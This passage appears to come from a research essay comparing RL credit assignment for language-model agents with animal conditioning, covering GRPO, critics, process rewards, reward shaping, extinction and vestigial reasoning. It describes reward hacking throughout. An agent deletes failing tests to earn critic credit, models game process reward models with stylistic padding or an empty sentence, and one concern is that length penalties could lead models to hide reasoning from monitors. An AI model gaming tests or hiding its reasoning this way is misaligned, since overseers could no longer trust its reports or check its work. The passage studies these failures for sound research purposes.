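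The chained schedule shows how a signal acquires this power. Suppose food is worth 1, there is no discounting, and the critic's predictions start at zero and move halfway towards their targets on every trial. On the first trial, the change from red to green produces no error, because the critic predicts nothing for either key. On the second, it predicts 0.5 for green and still nothing for red, so the change produces an error of 0.5. The error is 0.5 again on the third trial and then shrinks towards zero as red comes to predict food as well. The critic thus rewards an improvement on its previous prediction. This resembles Fantino's theory, in which a signal's value is the improvement on the average wait.

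A process reward is a conditioned reinforcer that developers design. They choose an intermediate event, such as a valid step in a proof, and the training program gives points for it whether or not the attempt succeeds. The penalty that Yang and colleagues used against needless searches was a negative process reward.

GRPO without a critic has no equivalent of a conditioned reinforcer. If two attempts both fail the hidden tests, every token in both receives the same negative advantage, even if the agent got nine of the ten visible tests to pass in one attempt and none in the other. Over many attempts, GRPO will still strengthen acts that make visible tests pass if those acts also make final success more likely, but only through the reward for the final result.

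A passing test therefore does not act as a reward in the update, but it is still useful as a signpost. The result becomes part of the text the model is given, and training shapes how the model responds to such text. On Shahan's account, signals work in roughly the same way for animals.

### Could an agent come to pursue the signal anyway?

An agent trained with GRPO could still end up acting as if passing tests were its goal. In training, passing the visible tests and solving the task usually go together, so a model that learns a general habit of doing whatever makes failing tests pass will score well. The updates won't favor solving the task over this habit until training includes tasks where one happens without the other.

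A sensible programmer runs tests often and keeps editing until they pass, so an agent doing the same is little evidence that it has come to pursue passing tests. Cases where the signal no longer predicts the outcome would give better evidence. For example, developers could tell the agent that the visible tests are out of date and contradict the specification, which the hidden tests follow. An agent that treats the tests as information should follow the specification. If the agent instead edits correct code to satisfy the outdated tests, and does so more often than before training, training has probably made passing tests something it pursues.

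The developers could also adapt the psychologists' test with a new response. They would add a command that prints "all tests passed" without running anything, and explain this in its description. In a second version, the command would print a neutral message. If the trained agent used the first version much more than the second, and the untrained model did not, the message itself would have become attractive. Without the explanation, the agent might use the command only because it mistook the message for a real result.

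A critic carries a more direct risk, because it can reward a misleading signal during training. Suppose the critic has learned that an agent succeeds 90% of the time when all its visible tests pass. An agent with a 30% predicted chance of success deletes the failing tests and runs the rest. The prediction jumps to 90%, so the deletion immediately gets a credit of +0.6. If the attempt fails a hundred steps later, the final error of −0.9 reaches the deletion at a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, which leaves a credit of about +0.59. Training therefore strengthens the deletion until the critic's prediction is corrected, which will happen as it trains on more of these failures, provided it can tell a deleted test from a repaired one.

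### When intermediate rewards part from the outcome

Developers use process rewards largely because successes can be so rare that outcome-only training gives the model little to learn from. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sampled attempts at several long tasks from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Of these attempts, 96.5% failed, and 85.6% of the groups of attempts contained no success, so the model would have learned nothing from those groups under GRPO. Yet the researchers counted 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts as showing something useful, such as a valid operation or measurable progress.

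A *process reward model* is a network that scores each step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one common form, in which the reward for step $z_t$ of a solution to problem $x$ is the logarithm of the model's estimate that the step is correct:

$$r_t = \log q_\psi(z_t \text{ correct} \mid x, z_{1:t})$$

This can favour unintended habits, even when the estimates are accurate. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so if a program adds up the rewards, an extra step can never raise the total. Ten steps that are each 95% likely to be correct score −0.51, whereas one leap that is 70% likely to be correct scores −0.36. The leap's higher score is justified here, because the ten steps are all correct only about 60% of the time if their errors are independent. However, if five of the ten steps help a reader but don't affect the answer, any probability below 100% that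 the model gives them still lowers the solution's score.

A worse problem, according to the textbook, is that a model that rewards plausible steps instead of valid ones can teach an agent to sound right while it becomes less reliable. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reward Under Attack*. They used GRPO to train a small Qwen model on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, with a process reward model as the only source of reward. They did this with two different process reward models.

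With the first, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 3 to 4%. To find out what had earned the extra reward, the researchers had another language model reword the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. On a later year's problems, training had raised the reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 43% of the gain. The remaining 57% may not reflect better reasoning, since hardly any more answers were right.

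The second, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, looks for the first wrong step, and the reward was the lowest score of any step. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The model being trained had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mathematical errors to penalize.

This was a severe test because the problems were probably too hard for so small a model, leaving little good reasoning to strengthen, and because there was no reward for correct answers. But adding such a reward does not always prevent the trouble. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a reward that gave 60% of its weight to a verdict on the whole solution and 40% to the average score of its steps. The model split its solutions into more and more steps. Under another scheme, which divided the step rewards by the number of steps, solutions shrank to a single step.

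The padding in those solutions differs from the incidental behaviour that outcome-only training produces, because an extra step that raises the average score has a real, positive contingency with the reward. Training therefore strengthens it every time, not just by chance. Unlike a critic, a process reward model that developers leave fixed is not updated in response to the failures it causes.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

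A bicycle-riding program from the 1990s shows what can go wrong with a simple reward for progress. Its developers, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, rewarded it for moving towards a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of intermediate reward avoids such loops. The developer assigns each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and pays the agent for the change:

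$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

For a coding agent, the potential might be the share of visible tests that pass. With $\gamma = 1$, an agent that raises this share from 0.2 to 0.9 gets a reward of +0.7. If it then breaks the same tests, it gets −0.7, so a cycle of breaking and repairing them earns no net reward.

The proof also requires the potential to be the same, usually zero, at the end of every attempt. The agent above therefore loses 0.9 at its last step, and its total extra reward is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. An agent that never improves on 0.2 loses 0.2 at its last step and also totals −0.2. The intermediate changes cancel, leaving only the starting potential, which is the same for every attempt at the same task. The extra reward therefore doesn't change which policy is best.

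If the extra reward adds up to the same total for every attempt, it has no effect in basic GRPO, because the constant cancels when the program subtracts the group's mean score. The shaping helps only if the program credits each step with the rewards that come after it. For a step taken in situation $s_t$, those rewards include an extra $-\Phi(s_t)$, whatever the agent does next. This term acts as a baseline that changes during the attempt, so an agent that is already in a good position gets less credit for whatever it does there. On average, an unneeded summary gains no credit from the shaping.

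One part of the TRCA method uses a similar reward but lacks the same guarantee. It rewards the agent for newly met conditions, such as finding a relevant object, by the difference between successive values of a running total. This prevents the agent from being rewarded twice for one milestone. But the total never returns to zero at the end, so an attempt that meets more conditions earns more reward even if it fails, and the best policy could in principle shift towards reaching milestones.

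The theorem also leaves the choice of potential open, as *GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper uses the logarithm of the chance of success from the current situation, estimated from all the attempts in a group that passed through that situation. In ALFWorld this raised the success rate by up to 24.6 points over GRPO. But the method needs situations that recur exactly, and two attempts at a large coding task are unlikely to share many situations after the first few steps.

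### Three ways of crediting steps

Other methods from 2026 keep GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt but adjust it for particular steps. Three of them are worth comparing with the signals that help animals.

*Hindsight credit* asks how much more likely an action looks once the outcome is known. If an action has probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ beforehand and $h(a \mid s, \text{success})$ given that the attempt succeeded, Bayes' rule gives

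$$\frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

A repair that raises the chance of passing from 30% to 70% has a ratio of 2.33, and a summary that leaves the chance unchanged has a ratio of 1. Burke and colleagues' model of learning in mice also works backwards from the reward and uses the same rule.

The left-hand side is hard to estimate. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) put the successful outcome into the model's prompt and have the model score its earlier actions again. They then divide each score by the average score of all the actions in the attempt, rather than by the action's original probability. In ALFWorld, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with this method had a success rate of 91.4%, compared with 77.6% with GRPO.

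That shortcut can reverse the ranking of actions. For example, a routine action might have a probability of 0.9 with or without knowledge of the outcome, while a decisive action's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4 when the outcome is known. The true ratios are 1 and 2. If the average score in the attempt is 0.6, dividing by it gives estimated ratios of 1.5 and 0.67, so the routine action gets more credit than the decisive one.

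*Verifier tracing* starts from the final check. A program that judges a flight booking might test whether the agent completed the booking, kept to the budget and chose the right route. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the check into such parts and uses the record of the attempt to find the action that settled each one. The method gives those actions extra credit or blame, and makes no adjustment where the record is ambiguous. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way reached 91.0% in ALFWorld and 81.7% in WebShop, compared with 72.8% and 56.8% for GRPO. Li and colleagues note that linking an action to part of the check makes the action eligible for credit but does not prove that it caused the success.

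In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) had the model itself identify the important steps. They trained search agents that summarise their work when their context window fills up, and had these agents cite the earlier turns that mattered. Cited turns get extra credit in successful attempts. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require many searches, the method beat the best competing method by 8.5 points with an eight-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a larger one.

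A model could cite every turn, or keep citing a favourite turn that doesn't help. The second habit would give a cited plan file extra credit in successes without extra blame in failures, upsetting the balance that normally keeps training from encouraging or discouraging neutral acts. Yin and colleagues address this by comparing attempts. If agents cite similar turns in both successful and failed attempts, the extra credit disappears. If agents cite them only in failed attempts, and in at least two of those, the blame can increase.

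Self-citation is the closest of the three to marking. The agent writes most of its citations before the outcome is known, in good and bad attempts alike, and a citation makes an earlier choice easier to connect with the result. Verifier tracing resembles a bridging signal because it joins an early action to a late result, but it makes the connection afterwards, from records, whereas a rat needs the signal during the wait. Hindsight credit has no obvious counterpart among the signals because it begins only when the outcome has arrived.

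In all three methods, unadjusted steps keep the advantage of the whole attempt. In a group where two of eight attempts passed, the coding agent's summary file would still get its +1.73, and the repair would get more.

### Testing step credit against replays

A method that improves success rates has not necessarily found the steps that mattered. Heady Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, replayed attempts from individual turns to test directly whether methods had found those steps.

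Zhang (not the author of the credit assignment survey cited earlier) recorded 50 attempts by a Qwen2.5 model in ALFWorld. For each turn, Zhang played the task to the end at least three times starting with the agent's actual action, and at least three times starting with each of four other actions drawn from the same model. Zhang measured the turn's contribution as the difference in average success between the actual action and the alternatives. This took 20,538 playthroughs, or about 400 for each recorded attempt.

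Only 30.5% of the turns made a measurable difference. Zhang checked whether three signals that developers use to assign credit to steps identified those turns: Tan and colleagues' hindsight ratio, scores from a larger language model acting as a judge, and the agent's own confidence in each action. For the hindsight ratio and the judge, Zhang mainly measured how well the scores ranked the turns within an attempt, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. As a control, Zhang shuffled each attempt's scores among its turns.

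| Signal | Ranking of turns (95% interval) | Interval for shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight ratio, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 (−0.11 to 0.08) | 0.01 to 0.11 |
| Hindsight ratio, Llama-3.1-8B | −0.04 (−0.13 to −0.02) | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Judge, Qwen2.5-7B attempts | 0.11 (0.03 to 0.17) | −0.05 to 0.12 |

Neither signal clearly beat its shuffled version. The judge was no better than chance at finding the turns that made a difference, though it did somewhat better on the easier question of whether a turn had helped or hurt, which it answered correctly 60% of the time. Low confidence was not a useful sign of these turns either, since the 13.1% of turns where the agent was least confident contained 11.9% of the turns that made a difference.

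The hindsight ratio mostly reflected how probable the action had been originally. The rank correlation between the two was 0.75 for Qwen and 0.70 for Llama, as one would expect from a method that divides by the attempt's average. In one attempt, the agent tried four times in a row to take the same cloth, although the first try had no effect. The scorer gave these repetitions a confidence above 0.9999.

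The replays are a rough measure. With three failures in three tries, the true chance of success could still be as high as 63%, since $0.37^3$ is about 0.05. Every replay and every alternative failed on two thirds of the turns, so some real contributions may have been missed. The test can also find contributions that aren't there, because Zhang counted any difference as a contribution. If an action makes no difference and the agent succeeds half the time regardless, three replays and twelve alternatives will give unequal averages about 91% of the time. Few turns were so evenly balanced, but some of the 30.5% must be noise, which makes any signal judged against the replays look worse. The test also had to leave out the 13.1% of turns where the model almost always chose the same action, which would include habits that have become nearly certain.

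Zhang also trained agents with several kinds of step credit, but neither these nor training on outcomes alone reliably beat the untrained model's 42.2%. The experiment could not have detected differences much smaller than 12 points, so it is weak evidence about whether step credit helps. Comparisons like this can also mislead when the credit rules lead to different amounts of training. Here, some rules gave many steps zero credit and the program dropped those steps, so the number of updates in a round ranged from 8 to 112, which produced the apparent differences between the rules.

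Tan and colleagues' gains on the same household tasks may therefore well be real without coming from better identification of the decisive steps. Giving more weight to probable actions in successful attempts could improve a model by making it more consistent, but it would also entrench habits. Suppose half of all attempts pass, and in those the hindsight term adds 0.5 more to the advantage of writing a summary than to that of stopping without one, only because the summary is the more habitual choice. Failed attempts contain no matching penalty, so training would favour the summary as strongly as if it raised the chance of success by 12.5 percentage points.

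Developers could use replays to train agents as well as test them, if they can run enough replays. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) proposes a method that replays only some actions, for agents that gather evidence to answer questions. A predictor estimates the credit for every action, and replays at randomly chosen points correct the estimates. In a standard correction of this kind, if the predictor gives a useless search a credit of 0.2 and the program checks one such search in ten, the checked search gets $0.2 + 10 \times (0 - 0.2) = -1.8$ and the other nine keep their 0.2. The average is zero, which is the right credit for a useless search. The method raised the share of fully correct results, evidence included, by about four points over a baseline with the same access to replays. For a coding agent, each check would require restoring every file and every running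 process to its earlier state and letting the agent finish the job several times.

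## How long useless behaviour lasts

Crediting steps more accurately can correct an agent's habits only while training continues. An animal keeps learning all its life, so a behaviour that is no longer rewarded usually fades, a decline called extinction. In *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, Skinner describes the basic demonstration, in which a pigeon pecks a key for grain. After the experimenter disconnects the feeder, the rate of pecking falls to its original level or lower.

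Extinction does not necessarily erase a habit, however. Skinner's hopping pigeon made more than 10,000 hops without free food before nearly stopping. When he resumed the food, the bird hopped a little after the first meal and more after the second, until it was hopping as fast as before.

### Occasional reward

Behaviour that was rewarded only some of the time usually lasts longer after rewards stop than behaviour that was rewarded every time. *Inhibitory S-R Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect* describes this effect as a challenge for many theories based on response strength. If each reward simply strengthened the response, the behaviour rewarded more often should last longer.

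An experiment with 24 students at the Technion in Israel showed the effect on a small scale. Each student chose between two buttons 200 times. One button always gave 8 points. For the first 100 choices, the other gave some students 9 points every time and gave the rest 17 points half the time and 1 point otherwise, which also averages 9. For the last 100, it gave everyone 1 point. Students with steady rewards chose this second button 92% of the time in the first 100 choices and 3% in the last 100. Those with irregular rewards chose it 68% and then 6% of the time. Irregular rewards doubled persistence, but from a very low base, and they made the behaviour less frequent while the button was still the better choice.

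*Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* gives two established explanations for why behaviour that was rewarded only some of the time lasts longer after rewards stop. In frustration theory, the animal has learned to keep responding while frustrated by a missed reward. In sequential theory, it has learned that a run of unrewarded responses tends to end in a reward. *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes a third, in which the learner needs more misses to detect that anything has changed. If every response used to be rewarded, a single miss is informative. If half were rewarded at random, five misses in a row would still happen by chance 3% of the time. If one in ten was rewarded, a run of misses would have to reach 29 before its probability fell below the usual 5% threshold.

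GRPO has no counterpart to any of these, because its update uses only the scores of the current attempts, not how regularly an act was rewarded in the past. It also lacks extinction in the ordinary sense, because if reward stops altogether, every attempt scores the same and the model doesn't change. When some attempts still succeed, the act declines reliably only if it lowers the chance of success.

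### What an act costs

Persistence also depends on *response cost*, the effort or lost reward that each act involves. Another 49 students did the button task, with the reliable button giving 5 points for some and 2 for others. After the change, each press of the old favourite lost the first group 4 points and the second group 1. Irregular rewards prolonged the old choice more when the loss was 1 point. Over all 200 choices, irregular rewards reduced use of the old favourite from 50% to 34% when the alternative gave 5 points, but raised it from 51% to 58% when the alternative gave 2.

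In outcome-only training, the equivalent of response cost is the amount $c$ by which a habit lowers the chance of success. The average push against the habit is $q(1-q)c$, where $q$ is the habit's probability. Adding up these pushes gives the number of updates needed to bring the habit down to 50%:

$$n = \frac{2x + e^{x} - e^{-x}}{\eta\, c}, \qquad x = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here $q$ is the starting probability and $\eta$ is the distance that one unit of push moves the log-odds. With $\eta = 1$, as in the earlier illustration of drift:

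| Loss in pass rate from the habit | Updates to go from 90% to 50% | Updates to go from 99% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 130 | 1,080 |
| 2 points | 660 | 5,400 |
| None | No average decline | No average decline |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would halve these numbers on tasks where half the attempts pass. Even so, a run of 200 updates would hardly reduce a habit that lowers the pass rate by two points and appears in 99% of attempts. The useless habits that remain after a long training run should therefore mostly be ones that have little effect on the pass rate, along with some more harmful ones that appeared in nearly every attempt early on.

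### How reward makes behaviour stereotyped

Reward can make a behaviour nearly constant even when many alternatives would earn just as much. Schwartz (1980), in *Development Of Complex, Stereotyped Behavior In Pigeons*, gave pigeons two keys, one that moved a light down a five-by-five grid and one that moved it across. A bird earned food by pecking each key exactly four times, in any order, and a fifth peck on either key ended the trial without food. Seventy different orders earned food, but each of the 12 birds settled on one that dominated its behaviour.

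The order was arbitrary, but having a fixed order was useful. A bird that pecked the two keys at random would complete the grid in only 70 of 256 trials, or 27%. A bird with a practised sequence is much less likely to fail the trial by pecking the same key a fifth time.

Extinction made these birds' sequences much more varied. But in Schwartz (1981), *Reinforcement Creates Behavioral Units*, where the favourite sequence appeared on about 90% of trials, extinction changed the order and speed of pecking in birds with less training but hardly at all in well-trained birds. Schwartz interpreted this to mean that reward had joined the separate pecks into a single unit. If so, a useless act would be harder to remove when it is part of a well-practised routine than when it occurs on its own. A coding agent that always reads a file, edits it, rereads it and runs the tests might keep the rereading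 for this reason, since each step makes the next more likely.

### Models that have stopped learning

After developers release a model, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) usually stay fixed. If a user deletes an unwanted summary file every day for six months, the agent is just as likely to write one the next day. The user can tell the agent not to write the file, but the instruction works only when it is in the text the agent is given. Extinction in the ordinary sense can't happen until the next training run.

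Training may not remove a useless habit. On average, it doesn't discourage a habit that has no effect on reward, and it doesn't discourage even a harmful one on tasks the agent always solves. A more capable agent therefore gets fewer chances to lose a bad habit. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA trained a reasoning model on mathematics problems with a limit on response length. In the middle and later parts of one run, the model solved nearly 40% of the problems in each batch on all 16 attempts.

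### Reasoning that outlives its use

*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that training can strengthen a model's written reasoning while that reasoning helps and leave it in place after it stops helping, much as evolution leaves organs that have lost their function.

Its main example is a model that recommends whether to approve loan applications. The reward follows a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. Early in training, a response that mentions the applicant is Canadian is more likely to end in approval, so training makes such mentions more common. The network also learns to base its recommendation on nationality without writing anything about it first. Suppose the model at first follows the rule 90% of the time when it mentions nationality and 60% when it does not. The contingency between the mention and the reward is the difference,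 0.3. Once the model can reliably follow the rule without the mention, it does so 99% of the time either way, so the contingency is zero and training no longer makes mentions more or less common.

In places the essay makes the simpler claim that training strengthens whatever reasoning happens to accompany a rewarded answer. This repeats the superstition argument, which fails because chance pairings cancel on average. The version based on correlation is sounder. Andy Arditi and colleagues, who ran the loan experiments, also tried hidden rules based on other attributes, such as income. Training tended to make the model mention an attribute more often if using it was originally correlated with correct answers, and less often if it was correlated with wrong ones.

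To find out whether the trained model still needed its reasoning, Arditi forced it to begin its response with the recommendation:

| Condition | Agreement with the trained rule |
|---|---|
| Model writes its reasoning first | 99.5% |
| No reasoning, original prompt that asks for it | 73.6% |
| No reasoning, prompt that asks only for a recommendation | 81.3% |

The essay concludes that the reasoning is vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar situation, since the model had always written its reasoning first during training. The difference between the two prompts partly supports this. Agreement rose by 7.7 points just because the prompt stopped asking for something the model couldn't give.

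But the model may also have been using what it wrote. Without written reasoning, it broke the rule in about 37 cases out of 200 even with the better prompt, compared with one in 200 when it reasoned. If guessing would be right 50% of the time, the model kept a little less than two thirds of its advantage over guessing. It could therefore do much of the task without written reasoning, but this doesn't show that the reasoning had become useless. Even if the model did depend on the reasoning, that wouldn't prove that the task requires it, because the model may have come to rely on it, as the coding agent did on its plan file.

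A fairer test would keep the familiar format but replace the content with reasoning that favours neither answer. The replacement has to be neutral because a model may follow reasoning it doesn't need. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. But on one dataset, Anachronisms, substituting incorrect reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers.

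Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, avoided the problem of unfamiliar prompts by training separate models to answer directly. They first trained a small Qwen2.5 model with reasoning on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. To measure how much the reasoning mattered, they cut it off at successive points and compared the probability of the model's answer with its probability after the full reasoning. On 19 of the 40 tasks, reasoning mattered less after training than before.

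On tasks where the reasoning had ended up both unimportant to the answer and too vague for another model to use, the models that reasoned scored 5.3 percentage points lower on average than those trained to answer directly. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned scored 18 points higher.

Unused reasoning is vestigial only if it was once useful, and not all of this reasoning was. How much reasoning mattered at the start of training correlated moderately (0.40) with how much it mattered at the end. On tasks where it mattered little at both points, the model may have kept a habit from before training. The 19 declines are better evidence for the essay's argument.

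Hard tasks limit how vestigial reasoning can become. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) argues mathematically that on maximally serial tasks, a model's accuracy depends entirely on the content of its written reasoning, however developers trained it. Many agent tasks are partly serial, since an agent can't read an error message until it runs the program. Parts of the reasoning can still be redundant. The essay's author suggests in the comments that a model might work out five steps of a proof at once and still write down all five. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models often settled on an answer well before they stopped reasoning, and that the later steps left its probability unchanged. Stopping once the model had settled shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance.

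### Would a length penalty remove the surplus?

One commenter on the essay objected that vestigial reasoning should mostly disappear if developers penalise length, reward only outcomes and test the model on familiar inputs. The author agreed that a length penalty would probably work but worried it would encourage the model to pack hidden meaning into fewer words.

Later experiments support the objection with respect to output length. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA gave no reward to any response that exceeded a fixed length. Together with several changes to the training method, this cut output by more than 70% without loss of accuracy. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that penalizes extra tokens more heavily on problems the model usually solves. It halved the number of tokens without a significant drop in performance.

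The form of the penalty matters for habits. A fixed limit puts no pressure on a response that is already short enough, however much of it is padding. Another method compares the lengths of the responses in a group. If $n_{\min}$ and $n_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths, a correct response of length $n$ gets a bonus proportional to

$$\lambda = 0.5 - \frac{n - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}}$$

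The shortest correct response gets 0.5 and the longest gets −0.5, so padding lowers the score even when every response is correct and the ordinary reward does not distinguish between them.

A length penalty removes short, useless acts much more slowly than long, useless passages, because a short act barely changes an attempt's length. Suppose a coding agent's correct attempts range from 100,000 to 140,000 tokens, and the unneeded summary file takes 400. Writing the file lowers the bonus $\lambda$ by 400/40,000 = 0.01. If the bonus has a weight of 1, this discourages the summary about as much as a loss of one percentage point in the pass rate would. By the earlier formula, a summary that appears in 99% of attempts would need more than 10,000 updates to fall to 50%.

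Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) address the worry about hidden meaning in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained three models with a generation limit, a target length or the comparison within groups, and measured faithfulness by how much the written reasoning helped other models predict the trained model's answers to similar questions. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, but mainly because the trained models answered less consistently, which no explanation could make up for. In one of the other four settings, the group comparison shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and faithfulness rose slightly.

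The researchers also added misleading cues, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a certain wrong diagnosis, and had a second model check the reasoning for signs that the cue had changed the answer. This mostly worked as well as before, although it could get worse when the reasoning became far shorter. The researchers didn't search for hidden codes, but if length penalties routinely hid the real reasons, the second model should have missed more of these influences.

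### The goblins in ChatGPT

Even a short habit can be noticeable. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the company found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated in "Nerdy", an optional personality with instructions to be playful. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Its rate of goblin mentions per response was almost 80 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

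The company then compared responses to the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score responses with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets the company examined. The words therefore had a positive contingency with the reward, unlike a pigeon's hop that happens to come before free food. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the words from that of the playful style around them.

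Oks (2026), in *Language models are weird for the same reason human cultures are weird*, instead argues that a learner that gets one score for a complex response has no information about which features earned it, so it reproduces all of them, including the incidental ones. That describes a single response well enough, but it leaves out the comparison between responses, and the creature words spread because a reward favoured them.

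The reward doesn't directly explain why the words also became common without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI applied the reward only under that prompt, yet during training, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. For a rare word, equal proportional increases mean nearly equal changes in log-odds, so almost the whole effect carried over from one context to the other. That is a much larger share than the 20% assumed earlier for useless test runs.

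Reusing model outputs as training data then gave the habit a second way to spread. Developers often train models to imitate selected responses from earlier models, a method called supervised fine-tuning. If 5% of those responses mention a goblin, a new model trained on them will mention goblins about 5% of the time, even if no reward now favours the word. Selection can also make the habit more common. If each round of selection raised the odds of a creature word by 20%, four rounds would roughly double them. OpenAI describes such a loop and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

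OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered them out of its training data. But GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality, had started training before the company found the cause, and it still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes an instruction that OpenAI added for Codex, its coding agent, not to mention these or other animals unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction suppressed the habit without removing it from the weights, and OpenAI published a command that let users run Codex without the instruction.

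### What makes a habit last

The references to goblins lasted because they used few tokens, training didn't penalize them, and OpenAI reused responses that contained them as training data. A coding agent's summary file could meet the same conditions. It uses few tokens, and the tests don't check it. If developers train the next model on the agent's successful attempts, they will also train it on the summaries in those attempts.

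Developers can filter out such examples, but some habits are easier to find than others. A program can search for the word "goblin" or for a file that no one requested. To remove needless rereadings, it would have to check from context whether each rereading was needed.

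## Incidental habits observed in trained language-model agents

Researchers have measured how often agents show several apparently useless habits before and after training. When a habit becomes more common, the reward may have favoured it, it may help in a way nobody has noticed, or it may be incidental. Researchers can't tell which from the counts alone.

### Walking in circles

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. They used GRPO with a reward that depended on the outcome, apart from a 0.1 penalty for each invalid action. Success in familiar rooms rose from 7.6% to 66.3%. In other runs they added credit for individual steps, using a second model to estimate from the log of each attempt the probability that each step had made progress.

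Their counts give these averages per attempt, which could last up to 50 steps:

| | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with step credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 45.5 | 27.2 | 15.7 |
| Returns to a place already visited | 7.8 | 11.6 | 3.8 |
| Visits to a new place | 4.4 | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| Steps with no effect | 17.4 | 4.6 | 0.5 |

The comparison with the untrained model is rough, because that model's figures come from 128 training attempts and the others come from 2,520 test attempts. Still, GRPO seems to have taught the agent to stop giving commands that do nothing. Returns became more common, even though attempts got much shorter.

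Some returns are useful, such as carrying a cup back to a cabinet. But returns made up 28.9% of the steps in the GRPO agent's successful attempts, compared with 17.4% for the agent trained with step credit, so many were probably unnecessary. An agent that circles can also run out of steps and fail, so outcome-only training should discourage circling. However, the attempts at a task often had no difference in outcome to learn from. In the first round of training, all eight attempts failed on 9 of the 16 tasks.

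The prompt showed only the last two steps, so the agents may also have circled because they had no record of where they had been. The agents trained with step credit had the same prompt and circled less, but they may have learned to search in a fixed order, which needs little memory. Giving the agent its full history would test this. If the circling stopped, the cause was limited memory rather than a habit that reward had strengthened.

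Other work on ALFWorld is consistent with this. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that agents repeated actions more often after GRPO. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RLVMR*, had agents label their steps as planning, exploring or reflecting, and used fixed rules to reward the labelled steps that helped. Redundant actions fell significantly, and a model with seven billion parameters succeeded on 83.6% of the hardest unfamiliar tasks. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) penalised repeated, uninformative actions, and its agent finished the same tasks with about 16% fewer actions than one trained by another method. These results show that developers can reduce the habit through training, but not why it arises, since a penalty on repetition would reduce it whatever its cause.

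### Reasoning that turns into a formula

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on simple games of up to five turns. In Bandit, the agent chooses between two options with uncertain payoffs, and in Sokoban it pushes boxes onto targets. Early in the Bandit training, the agents reasoned about the options in varied ways, but later they repeated the same phrases, a pattern the paper calls the Echo Trap. Over 200 updates, average reasoning length fell from 66 to 18 tokens in Bandit and from 307 to 90 in Sokoban.

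To test whether the reasoning helped, they also trained agents without it:

| Test | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 100% | 81.3% |
| Bandit with counterintuitive payoffs | 67.6% | 56.3% |
| Sokoban | 21.5% | 20.7% |
| Sokoban with new symbols | 18.8% | 26.2% |

Even the short, formulaic reasoning was therefore useful in Bandit, or had been useful while the agent was learning. In ordinary Sokoban it made no detectable difference. With new symbols it may have hurt performance, although the gap was only about two standard errors on 256 test games.

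The reward also explains part of the habit. The training program subtracted 0.1 from the reward if a response lacked a reasoning section, but it didn't check what the section contained, so an agent could avoid the penalty by writing a few stock words there. The program also divided each attempt's contribution by its length, which favours short successes and may have helped shorten the reasoning.

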